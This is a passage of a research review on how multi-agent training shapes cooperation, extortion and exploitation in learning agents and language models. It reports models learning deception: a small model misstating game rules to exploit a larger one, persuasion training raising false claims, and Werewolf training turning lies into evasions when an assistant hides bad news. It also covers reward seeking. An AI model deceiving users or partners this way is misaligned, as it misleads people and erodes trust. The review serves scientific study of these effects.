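The shaping agents in these experiments remembered a long series of games and tried to maximise their total reward over the series. Their naive partners remembered only the current game and updated their weights after each one. Shaping agents learned to extort naive learners even when they began by always defecting. When two of these extortionate agents then trained against each other, they became cooperative.

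In mixed groups, shaping agents learned to cooperate with each other, again even when they started by always defecting. Groups made up only of shaping agents never stopped defecting. These agents update their weights too slowly for a partner to see the change within the series of games it remembers. A shaping agent in such a group therefore gets no evidence that its current behaviour affects how its partner will play later.

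The account also explains how LOLA agents behave. A LOLA agent imagines a naive learner that starts with its actual partner's current weights. If the agent looks only a few updates ahead, the imagined partner can learn but still plays much like another extorter, so both pressures are present. If it looks many updates ahead, the imagined partner drifts from the real one and only the pressure to extort remains. Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA agents with a long look-ahead tried to extort each other and earned little, and that adding the missing pressure by hand improved their results. This is good evidence for the account, which correctly predicted both the failure and the fix.

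*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence from a tournament that included M-FOS, an earlier shaping method. It scores each method by its reward against copies of itself, on a scale where 0 is the worst tournament entrant and 1 the best. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS scored 0.005 after training only against naive learners, while a version that also trained against another M-FOS learner, in a growing share of its games, scored 1.028.

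Meulemans and colleagues also tested neural networks in a two-player version of Cleanup, where apples grow only if someone clears the waste. Paired with each other, shaping agents split the cleaning fairly evenly, but they exploited naive partners, which could not shape them in return, by getting them to do more than their share. The naive partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by other shaping methods, partly because the two sides spent less time attacking each other.

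### Cooperation in a mixed pool

In these experiments, the researchers had to supply the naive learners as a separate type of agent. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) asked whether a single type could fill both roles. They used small sequence models, networks that choose each move based on the history of the game so far. These models can adapt to a partner during a game without changing their weights, and Weis and colleagues expected this to make them open to extortion, like naive learners. Between games, ordinary reinforcement learning changes the weights, and this slower process can discover how to extort others.

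Each game was a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Two cooperators got 1 point each and two defectors got nothing. A defector who met a cooperator got 2, and the cooperator lost 1. Agents played half their games against another learner. In the other half, the opponent followed a fixed strategy set by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Agents didn't know which kind of opponent they faced and had to work it out from the moves.

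Weis and colleagues ran two learning methods ten times each. One was A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method. The other was their own, predictive policy improvement (PPI), in which the model simulates the next 15 rounds and favours moves that lead to more reward. The PPI models first learned from 200,000 games between random fixed strategies.

| Opponents in training | Does the agent know whom it faces? | Behaviour between learners |
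|---|---|---|
| Fixed strategies and another learner | no | cooperation |
| Fixed strategies and another learner | yes | defection |
| Another learner only | nothing to identify | defection |

Both learning methods led to the same pattern, which is surprising because the fixed strategies mostly reward defection. Over a long game, only about 7 per cent of strategies drawn this way give a higher payoff to a player who always cooperates than to one who always defects. Half of the training was therefore largely practice at exploiting others, yet the learners stopped cooperating with each other when the researchers removed that half.

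Weis and colleagues attribute this to the need to adapt. An agent that meets many unknown opponents has to find out how each one responds and adjust, which lets other agents influence it. An agent that always plays the same learner doesn't need this skill. Nor does an agent that knows its opponent's identity from the start, since it can have a separate routine for other learners and defect against them. Baker's agents likewise learned to reciprocate only when they had to judge a partner from its actions.

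When the researchers removed the fixed strategies from PPI training, they also replaced the preliminary games with random moves, which could account for part of the effect. However, the A2C agents also defected, even though A2C had no preliminary stage.

The researchers then tested the links in their explanation one at a time.

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. During a game, it worked out how its opponent played and settled on the best response.
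2. They froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, earning about 0.9 points a round with PPI and 1.25 with A2C.
3. They trained two of these extorters against each other. Each drew the other into cooperating more during a game, and further training strengthened the change.

The PPI extorter took the larger share but earned slightly less than the 1 point that mutual cooperation would have given it. The A2C extorter did better, although Weis and colleagues suspect that it found a complicated trick that worked against one particular opponent. Pairs of A2C extorters were also less reliable in the last test, where they moved towards cooperation at first but some then fell back into mutual defection.

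Weis and colleagues attribute these relapses to unstable training. Another possible cause is that the two extorters no longer met any fixed strategies and so gradually lost the tendency to adapt that made them open to influence. If so, cooperation would last only as long as the varied opponents stayed in the pool. One could test this by training a mixed pool until it settles into cooperation, then removing the fixed strategies and continuing training.

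The stepwise tests show that each step can happen, and the full experiment showed signs of the same process. Early in training, agents in the mixed pool began their games by trying to extort each other, then cooperated more as the game went on. But the evidence comes from small networks that played one game in pairs and could all put pressure on one another.

### Partners who cannot retaliate

A partner who always cooperates exerts no such pressure. Over 100 rounds, an agent that always defected against this partner would earn 200 points while the partner lost 100. If the agent always cooperated, each would earn 100. If cooperation in the mixed pool comes from mutual pressure, the agents should exploit such a partner as soon as they recognise it. Weis and colleagues' results fit this prediction. Partway through training, their agents already defected heavily once they had identified an opponent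 whose fixed strategy did not resemble tit-for-tat.

Using a different method, Lee and colleagues found a starker contrast. They trained a network as a learning rule that updates an agent's strategy after each 20-round match, based on the agent's own experience. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with this rule cooperated with a copy of itself in 99.8 per cent of the final rounds. Against a naive learner, it cooperated in only 16.4 per cent, while the naive learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent. With the payoffs in the extortion example, the naive learner would earn about 0.6 points a round at that stage, less than the 1 point it would get if both always defected.

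A fixed extorter could not push its partner that low, because the partner can always secure 1 by refusing to cooperate. Lee and colleagues' agent did so by changing its strategy as its partner learned. When they replayed the matches with the agent's strategy fixed after the first match, the naive learner cooperated only 14.1 per cent of the time.

This does not independently confirm the three-step account. When two copies played each other in training, Lee and colleagues credited both with their average score, so shared reward may explain why the copies cooperate. Shared reward cannot explain why the agent exploits naive learners, since it received only its own score in those games. The rule also did well when copies played each other in Chicken and the stag hunt, two games it had not trained on. An agent can therefore learn cooperation that transfers to new games and still exploit a weaker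 partner.

Weak partners might be safer in an environment where agents could see how potential partners had treated others and choose accordingly. An agent that exploited someone harmless could then lose better partners. Neither Weis and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues gave their agents that choice.

### Learners of different speeds

Variety can also lead selfish learners to cooperate without any shaping. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulated 2,500 agents who all played repeated games with one another. Each agent cooperated with probability *p* after its partner cooperated and with probability *q* after its partner defected. Every agent repeatedly adjusted *p* and *q* in whatever direction would most increase its average payoff at that moment, without accounting for how others would respond.

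The gap between the two numbers, *r* = *p* − *q*, measures how strongly a player reciprocates. Each extra act of cooperation costs an agent *c*, and its partner responds with *r* extra acts worth *b* each. Cooperating more therefore benefits the agent if the partner's *r* is above *c*/*b*, the same threshold that Hamilton's rule sets for relatedness. In the main simulations, the threshold was one half.

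With random starting strategies, only about one agent in eight reciprocated that strongly, so the population became less forgiving and *q* soon fell almost to zero for everyone. The outcome then depended on how many agents still had a high *p*. When all the agents learned at the same speed, too few did, and everyone ended up always defecting. When learning speeds varied widely, the slow learners still had much of their original reciprocity, which made cooperation advantageous for the others. The population moved to tit-for-tat and then to a forgiving version of it. Forgiveness stopped increasing when *q* reached about one half, because a higher *q* would have brought *r* below the threshold.

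Weis and colleagues' learners defected when they trained only against each other, but Wolfe and Plotkin's learners could cooperate without any fixed opponents if they learned at different speeds. This complicates the case for mutual extortion, because it means selfish agents can learn to cooperate without shaping, although shaping is one way to get there. The two results needn't conflict. Wolfe and Plotkin's agents were far simpler and always knew exactly which small change would help them most against the whole population, while a network learning from its own games has much less information.

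The two routes also produce agents that respond differently to partners who always cooperate or always defect. An agent that plays forgiving tit-for-tat almost always cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, while an adaptable agent from Weis and colleagues' pool would probably exploit that partner. Against a constant defector, the forgiving agent keeps cooperating about half the time and loses by it, while the adaptable agent soon stops cooperating. If the forgiving agent went on learning among unconditional cooperators, it too would learn to cooperate less, because their *r* is zero and it would earn more that way.

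Wolfe and Plotkin's population is large, but its members play in pairs. In a group dilemma such as Cleanup, an agent that punishes one player also harms the others, which may make it harder to shape a particular partner. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a shaping method, Advantage Alignment, that can handle more than two agents, but this doesn't show that training against a mixed pool would produce cooperation in larger groups.

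### Varied opponents and reward seeking

Apollo Research's framework predicts that varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simple mathematical model of training, in which reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough. This sounds like the opposite of Weis and colleagues' finding that varied opponents lead to cooperation.

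The two claims are compatible because the mixed pool also favoured a general strategy for getting reward. The agents learned to find out how an opponent behaves and then do whatever earns the most against it, which meant cooperating with opponents who could punish defection and exploiting most of the rest. A small network that only chooses between two moves is not reasoning about its reward, so the experiment is not evidence of reward seeking in Meinke's sense. But it does show how variety in opponents can make agents both more cooperative with their equals and better at recognising whom they can safely exploit.

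An experiment could separate concern for partners from skill at finding reward. Researchers would train agents in pools with different numbers of fixed strategies, keep total training constant, and then pair each agent with a newcomer that always cooperates. Agents from more varied pools should treat the newcomer better if variety encourages concern for partners, but should start exploiting it sooner if variety mainly improves their ability to find reward.

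## Training experiments with language models

Unlike the simulated learners, a language model already has habits when an experiment begins. Some come from human writing, in which people keep promises, return favours and hold grudges. Others come from its developers, who have tuned it to be a helpful assistant. Further training can therefore remove a tendency to cooperate as well as build one.

In early tests described in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds and cooperated at least as much as people typically do. GPT-4 was less forgiving, and in another experiment it defected in every round after its partner defected once. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent.

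A small set of examples can push the same model toward cooperation or competition. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes two versions of GPT-4o that were fine-tuned, meaning trained further after the original model was finished, on worked-out choices in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first. One version learned the choices of a purely selfish player, and the other learned those of a player with the partly moral preferences in Alger and Weibull's theory. The examples showed the model what to choose, whereas reinforcement learning only scores the results, which makes it less obvious what a model will learn.

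### Three games for pairs of models

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in self-play. Each pair played ten rounds of one of three games.

1. Repeated prisoner's dilemma: the payoffs are those of the extortion example, with 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. The prompts called the moves A and B and never named the game, so a model couldn't simply recall textbook advice.
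2. Split No-Comm: two players divide hats, books and balls, ten of each. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points to a player, and both players can see all the values. They claim items at the same time without talking, and if they claim too many, they share them in proportion to their claims.
3. Trust-and-Split: there are only ten coins to divide, but each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 and the other values it at 1. Each sends one message before they make their claims. Both see the hands and claims afterwards, so lies come out.

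The players do best in Trust-and-Split if they tell the truth and the one with the winning hand takes all the coins. Each player then gets 100 points in half the rounds, an average of 50 per round. But a player always gains in the current round by claiming everything. If both do so, each gets five coins worth an average of 5.5 points each, or 27.5 points per round.

### The drift towards greed

Piche and colleagues first trained the models with naive learning, and all of them became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, their payoffs started well above the payoff for mutual defection and gradually fell to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before becoming greedy, while the Llama and Gemma models played poorly at first and became greedy without first doing better. Small networks fail in the same way, and the language models' cooperative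 tendencies did not prevent it.

In Split No-Comm, the greedy models learned to claim as much as possible of every item, including those worth more to their partner. In Trust-and-Split, they learned to report their hands honestly and then claim all the coins. Lying would have gained them little, because their partners would claim everything anyway.

A model did learn to send false messages when its partner was more likely to accept them. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model about 17 times larger, whose weights stayed fixed. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one, and the gap in their rewards kept growing. Some of its messages misstated the rules. For example, when it held scissors and its partner held rock, it would write that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the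 coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. Another model learned to exploit GPT-5 nano in the same way, though the researchers ran that experiment only once.

Both victims were 2025 models set to low reasoning effort, and in one exchange GPT-OSS-120B reasoned about arithmetic but not about whether its partner might be lying. Stronger models might not be fooled. The more general finding is that the learner developed different habits depending on its partner, although its reward was its own score in both cases.

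Shared reward taught language models to cooperate with each other, but a greedy model could exploit them. Piche and colleagues rewarded each model for the pair's total in Trust-and-Split. With partners like themselves, the models earned 49.9 points each, almost the maximum. Against a greedy model trained with naive learning, they earned 17.5 and the greedy model earned 50.6. A player who claimed every coin whenever it had the winning hand would have earned at least 25, so these models must sometimes have claimed less when they had the winning hand. They had trained only with cooperative partners, like the agents in Melting Pot that trained on shared reward.

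A pair of models can earn a high group score even when only one of them contributes. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained small language models in cooperative games on a map. In some cases the reward rose because one model learned to do the whole task while its partner stood idle. The models worked together only when one model could not do the task alone.

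### Advantage Alignment

To get cooperation that could withstand greedy partners, Piche and colleagues used opponent shaping. LOLA was impractical because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, so they adapted Advantage Alignment, which needs far less computation.

An advantage measures how much better things went after a move than they usually do. Piche and colleagues estimated it by playing several games with the same random events, such as the same hands, and comparing each game's later rewards with the average of the others. Naive learning makes a move in round *t* more or less likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage, *A*¹ₜ. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

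*A*¹ₜ + βγ *A*²ₜ Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ *A*¹ₖ

where the sum runs over all earlier rounds *k*. The parts work as follows.

- *A*¹ₜ is the agent's own advantage in the current round. If β is zero, only this term remains and the method is naive learning.
- *A*²ₜ is the partner's advantage in the current round, which is positive if the round went better than usual for the partner.
- The sum adds up the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds. It is positive if the agent has been doing well, which often means that its partner has been cooperating.
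- γ is the discount factor, which makes recent rounds count for more than distant ones.
- β sets how strongly all this affects learning.

Suppose helping in the current round gives the agent an advantage of −1 and its partner an advantage of 3. With the values that the researchers used for the prisoner's dilemma, β is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. If there has been one earlier round, in which the agent's advantage was 2, the update for helping is

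−1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × (0.9 × 2) = 1.43

so the agent becomes more likely to help in that situation. If its advantage in the earlier round was −2, the update is −3.43 and it becomes less likely to help. The agent therefore learns to be good to partners after things have gone well for it and to hold back after they have gone badly. A partner that is also learning will then find that cooperation brings better results.

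The learning rule was designed to produce reciprocity. The games and payoffs were the same as before, so the cooperation came from the new learning rule, not the environment. The rule requires the trainer to know both players' rewards, but after training the model plays using only what an ordinary player can see.

Agents also played about half their games against earlier versions of themselves. The researchers removed parts of the method to see which mattered, and ran each test three times. Without the extra term, agents became greedy in every run, even with earlier versions as opponents. Without the earlier versions, agents became greedy in Split No-Comm but still cooperated in the other two games.

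### Cooperators, defectors and failed runs

The table shows average points per round for Qwen models trained with Advantage Alignment and for the simpler players. When a pair has two different players, the first number is for the player named first.

| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 127.5 each | 49.9 each |
| Two greedy players | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
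| Cooperator and greedy player | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent and greedy player | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

The trained agents got most of the gains from cooperation and lost little to greedy players. In the prisoner's dilemma, they lost only the first round to a player that always defected. Piche and colleagues also trained new models by naive learning against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent. The new models learned to cooperate with it because they could not earn more by exploiting it. An untrained model given written instructions to play tit-for-tat did reasonably well in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in the two games about dividing items.

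On average, the trained agents took more than their share from partners who always cooperated. Failed training may explain part of this, because the averages in the table include the two of eight runs in each dividing game that ended in greedy play. If the agents from those two runs treated cooperators as badly as the greedy players did, the agents from the other six earned about 43 points in Trust-and-Split, and their cooperative partners earned about 44. The successful agents may therefore not have exploited cooperators at all in that game. The same calculation for Split No-Comm gives about 131 points for the agents and 114 for their partners, so some exploitation remains there.

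The failed runs seem to have had a technical fault. The probabilities that the software used to generate text stopped matching those it used in training, and the models' language deteriorated. The method also failed on another model family, Olmo 3. When the researchers applied the same settings to it in Trust-and-Split, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed answers. They did not try adjusting the settings, which might fix the problem, but the positive results so far come only from Qwen 2.5.

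### One cooperative member in a team

A model can also learn cooperation from examples of cooperative argument, and it may then persuade others. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, each team discusses what to do and then votes. If both teams cooperate, each gains 3 points, and if both defect, each loses 3. If only one team defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Payoffs are 3, 5 and 10 times as large in rounds 5, 8 and 10, which makes late betrayal tempting.

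Hsing and colleagues had a larger model, Kimi-K2, play 10,000 games as a cooperative and persuasive team member, then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on the best of its reasoning and speeches. They tested the trained model in a team with four unmodified copies of Qwen3-14B. The training games covered topics such as climate policy and vaccine sharing, while the tests used new stories, including a trade war. Cooperation rose from 24.8 per cent with no trained member to 62.2 per cent with one, and to 95.6 per cent when all five members were trained.

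General practice at reasoning doesn't explain this, since a team of five models fine-tuned on ordinary reasoning problems cooperated only 31 per cent of the time. The trained model also influenced other model families, raising cooperation among Llama models from about 65 to 92 per cent.

To test whether the arguments mattered, the researchers muted the trained members, who could then say how they would vote but not why. Cooperation fell from 62 to 38 per cent with one trained member, and from about 90 per cent or more to 50 per cent with three or four. The 50 per cent figure is puzzling because three members who always vote to cooperate can outvote the other two. Either muting changed how the trained models voted, or the figure also counts opposing teams that mostly defected. The test supports the view that arguments matter, but it may not isolate their effect on the listeners.

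Hsing and colleagues also replaced the trained members with unmodified ones after a team had settled into cooperation. Cooperation fell from 92.6 to 64.3 per cent in teams that had contained one trained member, and from 100 to 82.5 per cent in teams that had contained three. It lasted best in stories that give a moral reason for it, such as the pandemic, and fell more in the abstract version of the game. The remaining members' weights never changed, and they could still see the good results of earlier rounds. A team can therefore keep cooperating for a while even if none of its members has acquired a lasting disposition to cooperate.

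The same method spreads defection. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on arguments for defecting and put it among Llama models, cooperation fell from 62 to 13 per cent.

### From team votes to trade

Sugarscape, a simulated world in which 100 agents need both sugar and spice to survive, was the harder test of transfer. Most agents need more of one than the other, so they have to trade with their neighbours. Either side can break its promise after agreeing to a trade. Hsing and colleagues ran one population entirely of models trained on the Red-Black Game and another of unmodified models, both with instructions to behave as selfish exploiters. The trained models completed 91.5 per cent of their trades and had a survival rate of 85 per cent, compared with 21.6 per cent and 13 per cent for the unmodified models.

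The training transferred impressively to a different task, even though the agents were instructed to do the opposite. But the trained agents were trading only with one another. In a mixed population, the effect on unmodified agents was much weaker. Neutral, unmodified agents completed 34.8 per cent of trades with one another when no trained agents were present. The figure was 30.2 per cent when trained agents with altruistic instructions made up 40 per cent of the population, and 38.2 per cent when they made up half. An agent that trades with one neighbour at a time can't address a whole team, and an unmodified agent may already have learned to distrust everyone by the time it meets a good partner.

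The trained models may be easy to exploit. Hsing and colleagues kept training examples that favoured cooperation whatever the other team did and removed any that reasoned about retaliation. This filter would have excluded tit-for-tat. A team that cooperated in all ten rounds against constant defectors would score −150 and its opponents 150, whereas if it also defected every round, both teams would score −75.

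The study measures collective welfare by adding the two teams' scores together, which hides the danger of exploitation. An exploited team and its exploiter have a combined score of 0, while two teams that defect throughout have −150, so being exploited scores better than retaliating. Hsing and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not work against agents that deceive strategically. A direct test would report the trained team's own score against opponents that keep defecting. The models that Piche and colleagues trained on the sum of both players' rewards suggest what such a test might show.

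### Training to win over an audience

Companies have more reason to train models to sell products than to cooperate. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used an audience's preferences to train models to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, or social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people with different personalities, all simulated by GPT-4o mini, said which they preferred and why. The model then trained on the winning version. In one form of the training, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

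The models became somewhat more persuasive. The trained Qwen model won 57.5 per cent of comparisons with its original version on social media, and the trained Llama model won about 56 per cent in sales. El and Zou checked one case with real people, who also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons.

The models also became less honest in most cases, although they were instructed to stick to the facts. The table shows the percentage of messages in which another model found each problem, before training and after the version of training that included comments.

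| Problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.9, 1.3 | 2.3, 2.6 |
| False information in campaign statements | 5.7, 7.2 | 5.1, 6.4 |
| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.7, 29.9 | 23.0, 25.0 |
| False information in social media posts | 1.7, 4.8 | 7.8, 5.5 |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6, 1.9 | 1.0, 1.4 |

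The largest relative increase was 188.6 per cent, in the share of Qwen's posts containing false information, which rose from about 1 in 60 to 1 in 21. One such post, about a bombing, gave the death toll as 80 when the news report said at least 78. On the same task, the Llama model became more accurate and also won more often, so the audience didn't always favour false posts.

These increases concern honesty towards an audience, which is only one part of cooperation. The competition was also limited, because each model's message competed with another message from the same model. A model trained to persuade a single customer, with no rival, might have learned the same habits. Qwen's misleading sales claims rose by 40 to 57 per cent although it hardly won any more often, which is hard to explain if misleading claims won customers. El and Zou tested for harm only on the training tasks, so it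 is unclear whether a model that learned to exaggerate in sales pitches would treat a partner worse in other settings.

### Learning from hidden-role games

In social deduction games, players cooperate with their teammates and compete against other teams. In Werewolf, for example, most players are villagers and a few are secretly werewolves. The villagers talk and vote to remove suspects, while the werewolves try to avoid suspicion.

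In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) first rewarded one model in each game only when its side won, and kept the other players fixed. This worked poorly. In Werewolf, the average reward reached about 0.88 but ended at 0.38. A win depends on many statements and votes by several players, so a model can learn little from it about which of its own actions helped.

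More specific rewards worked better. In Avalon, a similar game, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters improved its accuracy at identifying who was on which team from about 55 to 78 per cent. In another task, a model on the werewolves' side earned its reward by getting others to vote for an innocent player. One model's success rate rose by 28.7 percentage points, though others improved far less. Zhang and colleagues measured how well models read and influence others. Both skills can serve a cooperator or an exploiter, so the results provide little evidence about which of the two the training produces.

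He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, had more success training on wins and losses, perhaps because their models first learned from examples of winning play. One model played a single seat, with fixed teammates, against a stronger model, Gemma-3-27B. Qwen3-4B's win rate in three training games rose from 33 per cent before training to 57 per cent after the examples and 81 per cent after reinforcement learning. In three similar games it had not trained on, its win rate rose from 39 to 40 and then 54 per cent over the same stages.

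Players on the majority side became better at working together. In Werewolf, villagers voted unanimously in 64 per cent of rounds, up from 35 per cent, and the player who can check others' identities shared the results more often. These gains held against an opponent that the model had not met in training. Hidden players improved greatly against the training opponent, but not at all against the new one. They also told fewer outright lies and more often accused players they knew to be innocent, which nobody could disprove from the record of the game.

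He and colleagues checked whether this change extended beyond games by giving the model conversations in which an assistant has a motive to hide bad news. Outright lies fell from 47 to 31 per cent of conversations during reinforcement learning, while evasions and half-truths rose from 27 to 45 per cent. The share of truthful answers did not change significantly. The model seems to have learned a safer way to deceive through competition, which it then also used in a setting with no opponents.

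The 54 per cent figure for new games comes from the point in training where the model did best on them, so it makes the transfer look more reliable than it is. With more training, the figure fell to 45 per cent, while performance on the training games kept improving. A second run with the same settings reached 51 per cent early on and then fell to 38 per cent.

### Post-training and longer memories

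Most language models go through training that has nothing to do with games. Developers first train a base model to predict text. In post-training, they fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then usually train it further on human preferences or other rewards. Each stage could unintentionally affect how cooperative the model is.

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model play up to 500 rounds of four social dilemmas and varied how many past rounds the copies could see. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew. For GPT-OSS-20B in the prisoner's dilemma, it fell from 92.1 per cent with two visible rounds to 20.6 per cent with 80. Much of the cooperation returned when the researchers replaced the real history with an invented record of cooperation of the same length, so the content of the history mattered as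 well as its length. Occasional defections stayed in the visible history for a long time, and the models kept reacting to them.

To find out where this tendency comes from, *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three training stages of seven model families whose developers had released a model from each stage. Copies of each model played seven games for 200 rounds, seeing either the last two rounds or the last 40. The table shows the average effect of the longer history across six of the games. Its last two columns show cooperation in a three-player donation game with the longer history, at the highest and lowest benefits tested.

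| Stage | Change with longer history, percentage points | Cooperation, high benefit | Cooperation, low benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −1.2 | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| After fine-tuning on examples | −8.1 | 15.9% | 13.4% |
| After preference or reward training | −10.9 | 11.7% | 8.7% |

Most of the decline appeared after fine-tuning on examples, which is somewhat surprising because the examples show a model being helpful to users. The further decline in the last stage was small enough to be due to chance.

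The base models' 54 per cent cooperation rate may not be a sign of kindness, because a model that chose almost at random would also cooperate about half the time, regardless of the benefit or what had happened before. Base models were not random in every game, since they joined a group project about 87 per cent of the time when success was worth more than a safe alternative. But post-training made cooperation more sensitive to costs and benefits in most of the games. It may have taught the models to pay attention to payoffs and to their partners' behaviour, which led to less cooperation in these games.

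The post-trained models weren't purely strategic either. In some tests, the researchers told them that a public goods game was in its last round, when a selfish player should ignore the past and keep everything. Showing them past rounds still lowered their contributions by 12 to 16 points on average. This looks more like retaliation, or copying what others did, than a calculation about the future.

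Testing a model on a single decision can give the wrong impression of how training changed it. In one-off public goods games, models from the last training stage contributed 8.6 percentage points more than models from the stage before, but over 200 rounds they contributed slightly less. Later training can also restore some cooperation. In one model family with seven released stages, training to follow instructions raised cooperation again, though longer histories still reduced it more than they did in the base model.

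The comparison of released model families shows that the problem commonly appears at this stage, but it can't identify which examples cause it. The developers used different examples and rewards, and nobody varied one part of the training while keeping the rest the same.

### Transfer to new games and partners

Fine-tuning can also reduce the effect of long memories. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term results, taken only from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rose by 14.7 to 79.3 percentage points across all four games, and was close to 100 per cent in three of them. The researchers selected the examples for their style of reasoning, not their final choice, but 98 per cent ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned to think ahead or simply to cooperate, and it is impossible to tell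 which from this experiment because the model played only against copies of itself. The difference matters because a model that always cooperates would be easy to exploit.

The table compares the training experiments by what changed between training and testing.

| Study | What the model learned from | New games | New partners or judges | Partners who exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piche and colleagues | rewards adjusted to favour reciprocity | no | greedy and cooperative players, new learners | small losses |
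| Hsing and colleagues | cooperative arguments | trading and public goods | unmodified models from three families | hidden by the joint score |
| Liu and colleagues, *The Memory Curse* | reasoning about the long term | three other dilemmas | copies only | not tested |
| He and colleagues | winning hidden-role games | three similar games and other social games | an unfamiliar opponent | opponents always hostile |
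| El and Zou | an audience's preferences | no | people, for sales pitches | not applicable |

The best evidence of resistance to exploitation comes from agents that played only one game. Training transferred most widely in models whose examples left out retaliation or nearly always ended in cooperation. Including examples of measured retaliation and forgiveness might produce both resistance and wide transfer, but none of these experiments tried it.

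None of these experiments tested the third requirement for robust cooperation either. Testing it would mean teaching a model to cooperate and then training it again for its own reward. Piche and colleagues' first experiment comes closest. Their models had already learned some cooperation from human writing and earlier tuning, and about six hours of naive learning on a single processor removed it in the prisoner's dilemma.

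## Tests and observations of frontier language models

Researchers who train small models can change one part of the training and observe the effect. The strongest models come from companies that keep most of their training secret, so outsiders can usually test only the finished product. A difference in behaviour between two such models may suggest a cause, but the models differ in size, training text, examples and rewards all at once. Outsiders can still change the situation that a finished model faces, which can help to show why it cooperates, though not how its training led it to do so.

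### Similar skill, different cooperation

In April 2026, Affonso compared 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including prisoner's dilemmas, public goods games, auctions and bargaining. The prompts used neutral letters for the options and stated the number of rounds.

The models had similar competitive skills but differed much more in cooperation. In coordination games, where players gain by matching each other's choices, the models succeeded in 62 to 85 per cent of rounds. The standard deviation between models was 6 per cent of the average for coordination, 11 per cent for strategic reasoning and about 50 per cent for cooperation.

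Cooperation rates also changed a great deal between generations. Among OpenAI's Mini models, the rate fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 per cent in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 per cent in GPT-5 Mini. In Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 per cent in Gemini 2.5 and 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3. Anthropic's four larger models all had rates between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent.

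Affonso argues that all models learn logic and mathematics from similar text, while each company tunes its models differently for social behaviour. On this view, the developer is the main predictor of how cooperative a model is. The published averages support this only modestly. Developers account for about 40 per cent of the variation between models, but sorting the same models at random into groups of the same sizes would account for about 25 per cent on average. The averages for OpenAI's models alone range from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent.

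The averages also depend on who the partners were. Nine of the larger models played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The other 16, mostly cheaper models, also played one another, and some of those partners hardly ever cooperated. Most of the models reciprocate, so uncooperative partners lower their averages. Claude Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in the previous round 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. After the opening round, Opus cooperated about 68 per cent of the time and Haiku about 37 per cent. If Opus had responded in its usual way to partners as uncooperative as Haiku's, it would have cooperated about 49 per cent of the time, which removes most of the gap between the two models. This calculation probably overcorrects, because a model that cooperates more also gets more cooperation from partners such as tit-for-tat.

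Even a clear difference between developers' models would not show that tuning caused it, because companies also use different training text and model sizes. Affonso accepts that the data cannot identify the mechanism. Comparing the same model before and after post-training gives better evidence of tuning's effect on cooperation, but few companies release the earlier versions.

### Cooperation in the final round

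People cooperate only about 10 to 20 per cent of the time in a final round, when cooperation can bring no return. The table shows how often five of Affonso's models cooperated at different points in ten-round games, and how they responded to their partner's previous move.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
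| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% | 88.7% | 8.8% |
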